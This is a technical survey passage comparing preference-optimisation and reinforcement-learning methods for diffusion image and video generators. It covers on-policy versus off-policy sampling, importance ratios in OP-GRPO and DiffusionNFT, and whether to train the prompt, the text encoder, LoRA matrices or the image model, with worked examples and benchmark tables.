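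PNAPO (prior noise-aware preference optimisation) keeps the noise that each image was generated from. If a pixel has the value 0.8 in the finished image and −0.5 in the original noise, the halfway point on the straight line between them is 0.15, close to the pixel's actual value at that stage of generation. Diffusion-DPO draws new noise instead. If the new value is 1.2, the halfway point is 1.0, which may be far from the path that produced the image. Lu and colleagues prove that keeping the original noise can only reduce the error in the estimated path, measured by KL divergence.

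The procedure is simple:

1. The model to be tuned draws two images for each of 20,000 prompts, and the dataset keeps both images and both noise samples.
2. HPS v2.1 scores the images, which gives a winner, a loser and the gap $\delta$ between their scores.
3. Training applies the DPO loss to points on the straight lines between each image and its own noise.
4. The loss multiplies $\beta$ by $2\sigma(\delta)-1$, which is zero for a tie and approaches 1 for a clear win. It also gradually halves $\beta$ between updates 1,000 and 2,000.

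On FLUX.1-dev, Diffusion-DPO scored 30.84 on HPS v2.1. Stored noise alone raised this to 31.08, the changing $\beta$ alone to 30.96, and the two together to 31.71. HPS v2.1 had also labelled the training pairs, which could inflate this gain, but the score was still 31.49 when PickScore labelled them instead. With both changes, GenEval accuracy rose from 65% to 69% on FLUX.1-dev and from 68% to 73% on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Diffusion-DPO reached 66% and 69%, respectively.

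Training took 35.2 GPU-hours on FLUX.1-dev and 20.8 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, in both cases a twelfth of the time Diffusion-DPO took. One update should take about as long under either loss, so the saving presumably comes from needing fewer updates. These training hours probably exclude the time spent generating the 40,000 images. At 50 denoising steps per image, that takes 2 million steps, but the images are generated only once and later experiments can reuse them.

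The main comparisons don't include Flow-GRPO or any other GRPO method, so they show that offline training can be much better than Diffusion-DPO, but not whether it can match online training. PNAPO also can't use offline data as freely, because it needs the noise that produced each image, and photographs and web users' pictures come without it. The stored path comes from the model as it was at the start of training, and as the weights change, the same noise leads to a different picture.

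### Mixing stored and fresh images

A method can also take one image of each pair from storage and generate the other during training. *Diffusion-APO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for video generators and calls it half-online DPO. It pairs a stored video that people have labelled good or bad with a new one that the current model makes for the same prompt. The new video counts as the loser if the stored one is good, and as the winner if the stored one is bad.

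Half-online DPO needs no judge for the new video, which is an advantage where reward models are poor, as Zhu and colleagues say they are for video. But some labels are wrong, because a new video counts as the loser even when it is better than the good stored one. This will happen more often as the model improves. SPIN-Diffusion has the same problem with its curated images, and it lacks the bad examples that half-online DPO also uses.

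SePPO, another mixture, replaces the human-labelled losing images with samples from earlier versions of the model. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the released SePPO model had a higher PickScore than online DPO (21.40 against 21.26) but a lower ImageReward (0.54 against 0.69). The online DPO model had trained on labels from both scorers, so its lower PickScore is some evidence for using stored human choices.

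The mixture can also change over time. Zhu and colleagues begin with online and half-online DPO, using a ranking model trained on human labels to compare pairs in which both videos are new. They then switch to offline DPO on pairs that people have annotated. Automatic judgments therefore guide the broad search, and the scarcer human judgments are used once the model is already close to what people want. To get more from each new video, they add up the gradients from five timesteps before updating the weights, four from the noisiest fifth of the schedule and one from the rest.

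Stored data can be worth keeping even when generating new images takes little compute, because the data contain judgments that the model can't produce itself. SAIL, for example, needs its original human preference pairs in every round.

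## On-policy or off-policy: which version of the model made the images

Each update changes the generator, so the images used for that update then come from an older version. An online method can discard them after one update, use them for a few updates, or keep the best ones for much later. Reuse saves computation, but it biases a policy gradient unless the loss corrects for the difference between the version that made the images and the current one.

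### Why old images bias a policy gradient

A policy gradient is an average over the images that the current model would generate. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes, and an earlier version of the model drew only three in 20% of its images. After some training, the error rate falls to 2%. A batch from the earlier version contains the error ten times too often, and much of the update goes toward correcting a mistake that the current model rarely makes.

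The importance ratio corrects this by weighting each image by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. Images with three giraffes get a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, and the rest get 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. In 100 old images, the 20 mistakes then count as 2 and the other 80 count as 98, which matches the current model's proportions.

Reweighting works on average, but it can be very noisy. If the earlier version fused two of the necks in 0.1% of its images and the current one does so in 5%, the weight is 50. A batch of 1,000 old images contains about one such image, which counts 50 times, and a batch of 100 usually contains none. If the earlier version never made the mistake, there are no such images to reweight.

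For a diffusion model, the ratio has to come from the whole trajectory:

$$\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

A trajectory's weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step, so small differences compound. If the current model is 1.1 times as likely to take each step as the model that made the image, the weight is about 2.6 after 10 steps and about 45 after 40. If it is 0.9 times as likely, the weights are 0.35 and 0.015. In a group of 24 images where one has a weight of 45 and the others have a weight of 1, that one image accounts for two thirds of the total weight.

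DDPO and Flow-GRPO avoid multiplying the ratios across steps by clipping each step's ratio separately, but this only partly corrects for the difference between the model that made the images and the model being trained. The incomplete correction does little harm while the two models are nearly the same, and more harm as further updates separate them.

### A matter of degree

Even DDPO, which writers call on-policy, takes several updates from each batch of images. A method with an importance ratio in its loss is designed to train on images from an earlier version of the model, because the ratio is exactly 1 on the first update from each batch and has no effect until the second.

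Papers draw the line in different places. Flow-GRPO counts as strictly on-policy for Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OP-GRPO*, because it discards every trajectory at the end of a round. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, call their own method on-policy because it corrects for the mismatch with a ratio, and an older regression method off-policy because it doesn't. By that test OP-GRPO would be on-policy too, although its name stands for "off-policy GRPO". (On-policy distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's verdicts on the student's own images, uses the word in the ordinary sense.)

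How old the images can get and how the loss handles their age are more informative than the label "on-policy" or "off-policy". OP-GRPO and DiffusionNFT differ greatly on both points.

### OP-GRPO: keeping the best trajectories

OP-GRPO, from April 2026, adds a store of past trajectories to Flow-GRPO. One round goes as follows:

1. Most prompts in the batch come from the dataset, and the model draws a full group of $G$ images for each. The rest come from the store. For these the model draws $G-1$ new images, and the stored trajectory completes the group.
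2. Training updates the model on all the groups.
3. The best trajectory of each group is a candidate for the store. It replaces the lowest-scoring entry if its reward is higher. The store holds at most one trajectory per prompt, so a candidate whose prompt is already there competes with that entry instead.
4. The rewards in the store shrink with age, which makes old entries easier to replace.

Each entry contains the prompt, every noisy image, the log-probability of the trajectory and the reward.

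Stored successes are most useful on hard prompts, where every new image in a group may fail. If one of the group's 24 images is a stored success with a reward of 1, its advantage is 4.8 and each failure's is −0.21, so the model can learn from the group.

Correcting for the age of that one trajectory involves three models: the one that drew it, the one at the start of the round and the one being trained. Clipping is meant to limit how far the model moves within a round, but putting the model that drew the trajectory in the denominator of Flow-GRPO's ratio also counts changes made before the round began. If the model at the start of the round is already 1.3 times as likely to take a stored step as the model that drew it, the ratio starts at 1.3, and clipping can remove the step from the update. Zhang and colleagues found that using this denominator clipped over 40% of the stored samples.

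They instead leave the clipped ratio as it was, comparing the current model with the one at the start of the round, and multiply the stored trajectory's whole contribution by

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_{\text{start of round}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{stored}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

The share of clipped samples fell to 11.8%. Without this correction, training diverged.

The correction brings back the unstable product of ratios. The last few denoising steps make the instability worse, because the sampler adds very little noise there and a tiny difference between two models can change the ratio a lot. If their means for a pixel differ by 0.001, a typical draw at a noise level of 0.1 gives a ratio between 0.99 and 1.01. At a noise level of 0.001, draws one standard deviation to either side of the mean give ratios of 0.22 and 1.65. Zhang and colleagues saw the log-probabilities of stored samples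 drop sharply in these steps, and training on the full stored trajectory was unstable, so they use it only up to a cut-off and have the current model regenerate the rest.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling the corrected update unbiased. The ratio accounts for the change in the model but not for how the stored trajectories were selected. Each was stored because it was the best of its group, so it isn't a random draw from the earlier model.

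These are the results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a separate model for each reward:

| Reward | Training step | Flow-GRPO, at that step | OP-GRPO, at that step | Flow-GRPO, best | OP-GRPO, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 1,020 | 68% | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Rendered text | 720 | 70% | 81% | 92% | 93% |
| PickScore | 720 | 22.19 | 23.27 | 23.32 | 23.64 |

On average, OP-GRPO reached Flow-GRPO's final performance in 34.2% of the training steps. "Final" probably means the end of the 1,600-step run in the comparison, not Flow-GRPO's best result, because at step 1,020 (64% of that run) OP-GRPO scored 88% on GenEval, below Flow-GRPO's best of 95%. OP-GRPO's early lead is large, but the two methods' best results differ little.

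The saving comes from showing the model its rare successes again, not from drawing fewer images per step. Even if every group contained a stored trajectory, a group of 24 would still need 23 new images. When 5% of the samples were off-policy, training converged only 23.1% faster. With 25%, training was faster still but could become unstable or diverge.

### DiffusionNFT: learning from good and bad images without a ratio

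DiffusionNFT (diffusion negative-aware fine-tuning), which Zheng, Chen and colleagues introduced in September 2025, removes the ratio. It keeps separate weights for the model being trained, $v_\theta$, and the model that generates the images, $v_{\text{old}}$, which lags behind $v_\theta$.

1. The sampling model draws 24 images for each of 48 prompts, and a scorer rates them.
2. Each reward becomes a number $r$ between 0 and 1. The method subtracts the group's average, divides by a scale such as the overall standard deviation, limits the result to the range from −1 to 1, halves it and adds 0.5. An image 0.6 of that scale above its group's average gets $r=0.8$.
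3. Training adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ to each finished image $x_0$ and minimises

$$r\,\|v_\theta^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v_\theta^--v\|^2,\qquad v=\epsilon-x_0$$

$$v_\theta^+=(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,v_\theta,\qquad v_\theta^-=(1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,v_\theta$$

4. The images go in the bin, and the sampling weights move towards the trained ones: $\theta_{\text{old}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta$.

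The method treats $r$ as the chance that an image belongs to a set of good images. The two implicit policies $v_\theta^+$ and $v_\theta^-$ aren't separate networks. They lie at equal distances on either side of $v_{\text{old}}$, so when training fits the negative one to bad images, the real model moves the other way. (This $\beta$ sets the strength of the push and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

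Suppose one pixel of a noisy image could have come from either of two finished pictures with equal probability. The first has a velocity of 1.0 and $r=0.8$, and the second has a velocity of 0.2 and $r=0.2$. The sampling model predicts their average, 0.6. At $\beta=1$, the losses on both pictures are lowest at $v_\theta=0.84$, because moving away from the bad picture's 0.2 is the same as moving towards the good picture's 1.0. At $\beta=0.1$, both losses would be lowest at 3.0, which is far outside the data, so a smaller $\beta$ makes learning faster but riskier.

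Like pretraining, this method compares a predicted velocity with a known one, so it doesn't need the probability of an image or of a denoising step. It adds its own noise to the finished image, so it doesn't need trajectories either, and any sampler can generate the images.

DiffusionNFT can do without an importance ratio for a different reason. A policy gradient estimates how to improve the current model, so it needs images sampled from that model. DiffusionNFT instead trains towards an improvement on the model that generated the images, and that target doesn't change with $v_\theta$. Zheng and colleagues call the method natively off-policy. However, $v_{\text{old}}$ must be the model that generated the images. The argument would fail for photographs or images generated with classifier-free guidance, because 0.6 would no longer be the average velocity behind the noisy pixel.

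### What the DiffusionNFT ablations found

**How quickly to refresh the sampling model.** With $\eta=0$, the sampling model becomes a copy of the trained one after every round, which Zheng and colleagues call fully on-policy. Learning was fast at first, but training then became unstable and collapsed. With $\eta=0.9$, the weights in the mixture are on average nine rounds behind the latest, and training was stable but very slow. The best schedule raised $\eta$ from near zero to 0.5, where the average lag is one round.

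This is the most direct test of image age in the literature on these methods, but it also changes the centre of the two implicit policies, because the model that generates the images serves as that centre. The collapse at $\eta=0$ may therefore come from the centre moving too fast rather than from the images being too recent.

**Training without negatives.** When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term of the loss, the rewards collapsed almost at once. They point out that language models, by contrast, train well on good answers alone. The theory doesn't predict the collapse, since the positive term alone would also lead to 0.84 in the example above. Noise is a plausible cause. With both terms, an average image with $r=0.5$ doesn't change the model at the start of a round, but with only the first term the model keeps training on its own mediocre images.

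DiffusionNFT got better results with deterministic samplers than with random ones, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. A more accurate second-order sampler slightly improved GenEval scores but made no difference on PickScore. Flaws in the images matter more for DiffusionNFT than for Flow-GRPO because DiffusionNFT uses the images as training targets.

Training was more stable when noisier images had more weight, and it collapsed with a weight of $1-t$, which favours nearly clean images. The default method divides the squared error in the predicted image by its mean absolute error. This also gives more weight to noisier images (large $t$), because an error in velocity is multiplied by $t$ in the predicted image. The default method performed as well as the fixed schedules or better.

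The parameter $\beta$ controls the strength of the push. Training was stable with values near 1. Zheng and colleagues used either 1 or, for a faster rise in reward, 0.1.

### How fair is the comparison with Flow-GRPO?

DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 24% to 98% within 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%. Zheng and colleagues estimate that DiffusionNFT is 3 to 25 times more efficient, depending on the reward.

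The starting figure of 24% is for the model without guidance. Guidance alone brings it to 63%, so more than half of the gain is something that users of the original model already had. The Flow-GRPO result comes from the released model, which uses guidance and therefore needs twice as many network passes per denoising step. An appendix to the paper has a cleaner comparison, with both methods starting from the unguided model:

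| Reward | Original, unguided | Original, guided | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 24% | 63% | 97% after 4,000 iterations | 98% after 1,000 |
| Rendered text | 12% | 59% | 96% after 1,000 | 97% after 150 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 | 23.62 after 4,000 | 24.03 after 2,000 |

Here DiffusionNFT needs between a half and about a seventh of the iterations that Flow-GRPO does, and the final scores are close. Training on GenEval alone made text rendering worse under both methods. DiffusionNFT's model rendered text correctly 36% of the time and Flow-GRPO's 30%, against 59% for the guided original. Zheng and colleagues then trained one unguided model on five rewards in turn, and after 1,700 iterations it reached 94% on GenEval, 91% on text and 23.80 on PickScore. Later work has criticised the look of DiffusionNFT's images, and these scores aren't enough to judge that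 criticism.

An outside comparison gives DiffusionNFT a smaller advantage over Flow-GRPO. The method of Choi, Zhu and colleagues, which the GRPO survey lists as GRPO-ELBO-ODE, was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT. This implies that DiffusionNFT is about 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO.

Their experiments also suggest that the age of the images has little to do with this. Their method works with any sampler, and it converged 4.68 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with a deterministic one but only 1.24 times as fast with a random one. Both versions needed a similar number of prompts, but the random sampler took about 40 steps to produce a clean image and the deterministic one took 10. Clipping didn't help either. With the same sampler and probability estimate, GRPO with clipping reached 94% and three losses without it reached 96%.

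### MeanFlowNFT: the same idea for generators with four steps

A MeanFlow model generates an image in a few large steps. For each step, it predicts the average velocity $u$ over the interval from time $t$ back to $s$, rather than the velocity at one moment, and multiplies $u$ by $t-s$ to get the size of the step. DiffusionNFT doesn't apply directly to MeanFlow models because its argument requires a network that predicts the velocity at a single moment.

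Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MeanFlowNFT*, recover that velocity from the average one:

$$v(x_t,t)=u(x_t,s,t)+(t-s)\,\frac{d}{dt}u(x_t,s,t)$$

If the velocity along a path is $0.4+0.4t$, the average between 0 and $t$ is $0.4+0.2t$. At $t=1$ the average is 0.6 and its rate of change is 0.2, so the formula gives $0.6+0.2=0.8$, the correct velocity at that moment. Training applies the DiffusionNFT loss to this reconstructed velocity, while sampling still takes large jumps using the average velocity.

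The slow refresh keeps the trained and sampling models' predictions close, but not the rates at which those predictions change. When each model used its own rate of change, the reward rose briefly and then collapsed. MeanFlowNFT therefore computes the rate once, from the sampling model, and uses it for both. Training also became unstable when MeanFlowNFT estimated that rate along the trained model's own velocity, so it uses the known velocity $\epsilon-x_0$ instead.

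| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Steps | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS v2 | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyFlow, the MeanFlow starting model | 4 | 1.11 | 22.48 | 0.297 | 45% |
| AnyFlow with plain DiffusionNFT | 4 | 1.24 | 23.09 | 0.292 | 59% |
| MeanFlowNFT | 4 | 1.45 | 23.50 | 0.327 | 65% |
| DiffusionNFT on the ordinary model | 40 | 1.41 | 23.64 | 0.324 | 91% |

With a tenth of the steps, MeanFlowNFT matches the 40-step model on preference scores but scores far lower on text. The number of steps may not be the main reason for the lower text score. MeanFlowNFT was trained only on CLIPScore, PickScore and HPS v2, while the 40-step model's text score matches that of the version also trained on text. Plain DiffusionNFT was unstable on all three few-step models that Huang and colleagues tried, and on one it diverged within 400 training steps.

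### Velocity matching: where the ratio went

Reward-based velocity matching (RVM), from August 2026, puts DiffusionNFT in a wider family of losses that combine reward weighting with an anchor. Choi, Guo and colleagues show that several methods with quite different derivations make updates of this form. They differ mainly in which model draws the images and which one serves as the anchor:

| Method | Model that draws the images | Anchor | Importance ratio |
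|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage weighted matching (AWM) | The current one | The frozen original | No |
| Reinforce adjoint matching (RAM) | The current one | The frozen original | No |
| Exact policy gradient (Choi, Zhu and colleagues) | A recent one | The frozen original | Yes |
| DiffusionNFT | A running average of past weights | The same running average | No |
| RVM | A recent one | Any, or none | No |

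AWM and RAM are on-policy, so their ratio would be 1 anyway. RVM leaves the ratio out even when the images are slightly old. RVM's stated reason is that the estimated ratios are biased and noisy, so the correction can do more harm than the mismatch. That seems reasonable for images a few updates old, but it would be harder to defend for a store like OP-GRPO's, because RVM with a frozen anchor lacks DiffusionNFT's guarantee that the target improves on the model that generated the images.

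Velocity-matching methods also have less noisy training targets. When an image scores well, Flow-GRPO reinforces each step that led to it, including the random noise in that step, whereas velocity matching trains the predicted velocity to point straight at the finished image. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) derives both updates from one importance-sampling formula and attributes the difference in performance to this reduction in variance. Its experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image support this explanation.

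RVM trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text with 95% accuracy, compared with 93% for DiffusionNFT, 92% for Flow-GRPO and 80% for AWM. RVM also had the highest PickScore, 23.03, but PickScore was one of its training rewards, while the released Flow-GRPO model was trained only on the text reward. The reduction in compute is clearer for video, where a round of 256 videos on Wan2.1 took an estimated 5.8 GPU-hours with RVM and 13.5 with Flow-GRPO, because RVM samples without guidance and updates the model at fewer noise levels.

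The anchor matters less in practice than in theory. The default video runs had no anchor. Since the rewards in a group average to zero, the loss then has no minimum, and in principle the model could drift without limit, but it still improved over 90 iterations. Adding an anchor with guidance raised the score for matching the prompt from 76.3 to 78.9 but slightly lowered the overall score, from 84.4 to 84.2.

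The same experiments include the closest thing in this family to a direct comparison of on-policy and off-policy sampling. RAM draws every image from the current model, while DiffusionNFT draws from a running average of the model. On Wan2.1, DiffusionNFT had the higher overall score, 82.95 against 81.95. On SkyReels, which animates a still image, RAM scored higher, 86.61 against 86.16. The two methods also use different anchors, so even these small gaps can't be attributed to which version of the model made the images.

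## Which part is trained: the prompt, the text encoder or the image model

Most of the methods so far change the image model, but training can also act on what the image model receives. A request becomes a picture in four stages:

1. Someone writes a prompt, and a program may reword it.
2. The text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, once per picture.
3. The image model reads these numbers at every denoising step. With classifier-free guidance it also makes a second prediction, usually from an empty prompt.
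4. The sampler uses the predictions to take the next step, and a random sampler adds fresh noise.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, textual methods act on the prompt or the text encoder, and visual methods act on the image model. Their table lists 27 methods as visual only, 6 as textual only and 3 as both, which they call multimodal. In their survey of diffusion alignment, Liu and colleagues instead classify prompt rewriters as test-time alignment, because the image model's weights stay the same. That label can mislead readers about training time, since some rewriters take days to train.

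### Promptist: a language model that rewrites the request

Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a small language model, GPT-2 with 117 million weights, to turn plain requests into prompts that Stable Diffusion responds to well. They call it Promptist. Training went as follows:

1. They collected 90,000 prompts that people had refined by hand, from the gallery website Lexica.
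2. They made four plainer versions of each, for instance by cutting the style words or having another language model rephrase the prompt. This gave 360,000 pairs.
3. GPT-2 learned to produce the refined prompt from the plain one.
4. PPO then continued the training on about 1.2 million plain prompts, captions and labels. For each one, GPT-2 proposed rewrites, Stable Diffusion drew three images from one of them, and their average reward updated GPT-2.

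The reward is

$$\big[a(\text{new})-a(\text{old})\big]+\min(20s-5.6,\;0)-\eta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{step 3}}}$$

The first term is the gain in aesthetic score over images from the original request. In the second, $s$ is the CLIP similarity between the new image and the original request, not the rewritten one. The last term keeps GPT-2 close to its state after step 3. If a rewrite raises the aesthetic score from 5.5 to 6.2 and the similarity is 0.26, the first two terms add up to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The second term stays at zero above a similarity of 0.28, so following the request more closely than that earns no extra reward.

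Promptist therefore makes pictures prettier but not more accurate. On prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of user prompts, the aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26 while the similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Prompts that users had refined themselves reached 5.87 at the same similarity. PPO helped most on ordinary photo captions, where the gain in reward was 0.28 after step 3 and 0.48 after step 4. Adding a fixed list of style words to every caption worked much less well. The best of six lists scored −0.20, compared with −0.38 for the captions alone and 0.10 for Promptist. The PPO stage took 2.5 days on 32 V100 processors.

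According to *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), BeautifulPrompt also combines supervised training with reinforcement learning, while Prompt Expansion and UF-FGTG learn from large datasets of expanded prompts.

*Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PAE (prompt auto-editing), which also decides how strongly each added phrase counts and during which denoising steps. It might add "highly detailed" at 0.75 of the normal strength, for the second half of the steps only. PAE sets the strength by multiplying the text encoder's output for the phrase by the chosen weight. On Lexica prompts, PAE's images scored at least as high on PickScore as those from the plain prompt in 73.9% of cases, compared with 68.4% for Promptist. On photo captions the two methods were almost level, at 53.8% and 53.4%. PickScore was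 part of PAE's reward but not Promptist's, so PAE's lead on Lexica isn't all due to its finer control.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt describes what the picture should avoid. It replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, so the guidance formula pushes the picture away from that content.

Ogezi and Shi (2024), in *Optimizing Negative Prompts for Enhanced Aesthetics and Fidelity in Text-To-Image Generation*, trained a small T5 language model to write negative prompts. Their method, NegOpt, first learns from a set of 5,790 popular posts on the website Playground AI, then uses PPO on 466 of the most popular. The reward gives aesthetics five times the weight of prompt-following or fidelity. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 2. The Inception Score measures quality and variety, and the last column is the average place that people gave each method among six:

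| Negative prompt | Inception Score | CLIP | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.58 | 32.2 | 6.08 | 3.42 |
| Written by users | 6.82 | 31.0 | 6.28 | 2.96 |
| NegOpt, supervised only | 7.16 | 30.6 | 6.28 | 2.82 |
| NegOpt with PPO | 7.08 | 30.9 | 6.30 | 2.90 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from having a negative prompt at all. PPO adds 0.02 to the aesthetic score, and people ranked the result slightly lower. NegOpt may not adapt to the request, since it wrote almost the same list, including "deformed hands" and "long neck", for a woman's portrait and for an elven cottage in the woods. One good fixed list might work as well, but the comparison doesn't include one. ReNeg, which Liu and colleagues mention in their survey, uses rewards to learn a single negative embedding for all prompts.

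### Searching for a better wording

OPT2I needs no training. Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, have a large language model search for a better wording of each request:

1. The generator draws four images from the user's prompt, and a scorer checks them against it.
2. The language model receives the best prompts so far, up to five, with their scores, and proposes five new ones.
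3. The generator draws four images from each, and the scorer checks them against the original prompt.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to 30 times, and the best prompt wins.

One scorer splits the request into yes-or-no questions. For a bike lying on the ground and covered in snow, the questions are whether there is a bike, whether it is lying on the ground and whether snow covers it. A vision-language model answers them from the image, and the language model receives the answers, which can show that the snow is missing.

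The largest gain on this scorer was 24.9 points, on 185 difficult prompts. But Mañas and colleagues also tried 150 random paraphrases, written without feedback, and kept the best one. In one set-up on photo captions, this gained 10.7 points, compared with 11.2 for OPT2I, so most of the improvement there came from trying many wordings. Part of it may also be luck, because four images per prompt are a small sample for choosing among 150 prompts. A full search also takes 600 images for a single request.

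### Tuning the text encoder

*TextCraftor* (2024) tunes the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with reward gradients. With $e$ for the encoder's output and $\phi$ for its weights, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi r=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial e}\cdot\frac{\partial e}{\partial\phi}$$

Computing the middle factor requires backpropagating through the image model, so freezing that model doesn't avoid the memory this takes. Flow-Factory saved time and memory by encoding each prompt only once, which isn't possible when the encoder is being trained.

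Training the text encoder allows more changes than rewriting the prompt, because the encoder can learn to produce numbers that no wording would have produced before. The training needs only prompts and reward functions, and a similarity constraint guards against collapse. Without further training, the tuned encoder also improved two other tools built on Stable Diffusion 1.5: ControlNet, which adds control inputs such as sketches, and inpainting, which fills in part of an image. It wouldn't work with an image model trained on a different encoder's output. Tuning the image model as well improved the pictures further, so tuning the encoder alone doesn't achieve all the improvement possible with the reward.

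### All the weights of the image model, or a few added ones

Training can update every weight of the image model or leave them alone and add small matrices. The second option is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where training changes only $A$ and $B$, and $s$ sets their strength. If $W$ is 1,280 by 1,280, it holds 1.64 million weights. At rank 4, $B$ is 1,280 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 1,280, which makes 10,240 weights, or 0.6%. $B$ starts at zero, so the first image is exactly what the original model would have drawn.

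LoRA saves the most memory in the optimiser. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every trained weight, in addition to the gradient. At four bytes each, all three values take up 30 gigabytes when training 2.5 billion weights, and about 0.2 gigabytes when training LoRA matrices 0.6% of that size. Backpropagation still needs memory for intermediate values, which is why LoRA only halved the total for AlignProp.

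LoRA also makes forgetting reversible. Full training overwrites $W$, but LoRA leaves it unchanged, so setting $s=0$ restores the original model. This also provides the reference model for a KL penalty without a second copy in memory. Values of $s$ between 0 and 1 partly undo the training, which Clark and colleagues found most effective against over-optimisation. The model can still collapse while the LoRA matrices are active, and Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that even low-rank changes can undo safety training.

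LoRA matrices are small, so they are easy to store and combine. VersaT2I, one of the methods in Wu and colleagues' table, uses a mixture of LoRA models to cover several aspects of image quality.

### Training the rewriter and the generator together

A prompt rewriter is normally trained to suit a fixed image generator. *UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains both at once, using Bagel, a single model that can generate text and images. Bagel reasons about the prompt and writes a fuller description, then generates an image from it by flow matching. For each prompt, UniGRPO produces a group of descriptions with one image each, and a reward model scores the images. Each image's group advantage applies to every word of its description and to its denoising steps.

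They also trained each half alone. The writing-only version, TextGRPO, is a present-day counterpart to Promptist, with GRPO in place of PPO. All four models below write a description first and share the same fine-tuned starting point:

| What GRPO trains | Internal prompt-following test | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.7% | 82% |
| Writing (TextGRPO) | 80.8% | 88% |
| Drawing (Flow-GRPO) | 82.1% | 86% |
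| Both (UniGRPO) | 83.8% | 90% |

On GenEval, improving the prompts helped more than improving the image model. The two gains overlap. On the internal test, improving the prompts alone added 3.1 points and training the image model alone added 4.4, but doing both added 6.1 rather than 7.5. The lead of 1.7 points over training the image model alone is modest, since that test has only 150 prompts.

Training the two parts one after the other did worse, at 79.9% and 87%. But that run trained the image model with ReFL, which had barely helped, so the result is weak evidence that joint training is better than sequential training. Joint training also collapsed in a version that used a different loss for the image model.

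UniGRPO changes Flow-GRPO by training without classifier-free guidance, which halves the network passes per step. Results were as good or better when guidance was switched back on for testing. UniGRPO also replaces the KL penalty with the unweighted squared distance between the trained and reference models' velocities. The KL penalty divides that distance by the noise variance, so it barely restrains the noisiest steps, and grid-like artefacts appeared by update 250 when it was used.

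Two other methods, PromptRL and DualGRPO, train a separate language model alongside the image model. A third, SepGRPO, alternates between training the language and image halves of Bagel.

### Steering the noise without training

Some methods change neither the prompt nor any weights, so a classification by trained component has no place for them. Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024), in *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, choose the noise that a random sampler adds. At each denoising step:

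1. They draw, say, 16 noise samples and take a trial step with each.
2. A deterministic sampler completes each trial to a finished image, which a judge scores.
3. Each noise sample gets the weight $\tanh\big((R_k-\bar R)/\tau\big)$, where $R_k$ is its score, $\bar R$ the average and $\tau$ a scale such as the standard deviation.
4. The weighted sum of the samples, rescaled to the length of ordinary noise, drives the real step.

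With two samples that score 5 and 6, and $\tau=0.5$, the weights are −0.76 and 0.76. The worse sample isn't thrown away but reversed.

The judge does not have to be differentiable. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini and a person clicking on the best image. With an aesthetic predictor as judge, Stable Diffusion 1.4's average aesthetic score rose from 5.34 to 7.35. Generating ordinary images for the same amount of time and keeping the best gave 6.32. The ImageReward score stayed at about zero when the judge scored only aesthetics, so a narrow judge is as risky here as in training.

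Steering took 18 minutes per image, compared with 5 seconds without it. DRTune's two hours of training on four processors use as much processor time as steering about 27 images. Steering therefore suits a few important images or a reward that changes with every user.

### What the choice of part decides

The first practical difference is how much of the generator has to be open:

| Method | Access to the generator | What learns |
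|---|---|---|
| Promptist | Prompt in, picture out | A language model |
| OPT2I | Prompt in, picture out | Nothing |
| NegOpt | A field for negative prompts | A language model |
| PAE | The encoder's output, at every step | A language model |
| Sampling Demons | The noise at every step | Nothing |
| TextCraftor | All weights, for backpropagation | The text encoder |
| LoRA | All weights | Added matrices |

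A rewriter can send its text to any generator, but the text may not suit that generator. Promptist worked on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are close relatives. When Ogezi and Shi ran it on Stable Diffusion 2, which has a different text encoder, the CLIP score fell from 32.2 to 20.5 and people ranked Promptist last of six. The test prompts were already full of style words, so Promptist had little to add. Negative prompts have no effect on a generator that runs without guidance, because it makes no second prediction for them to change.

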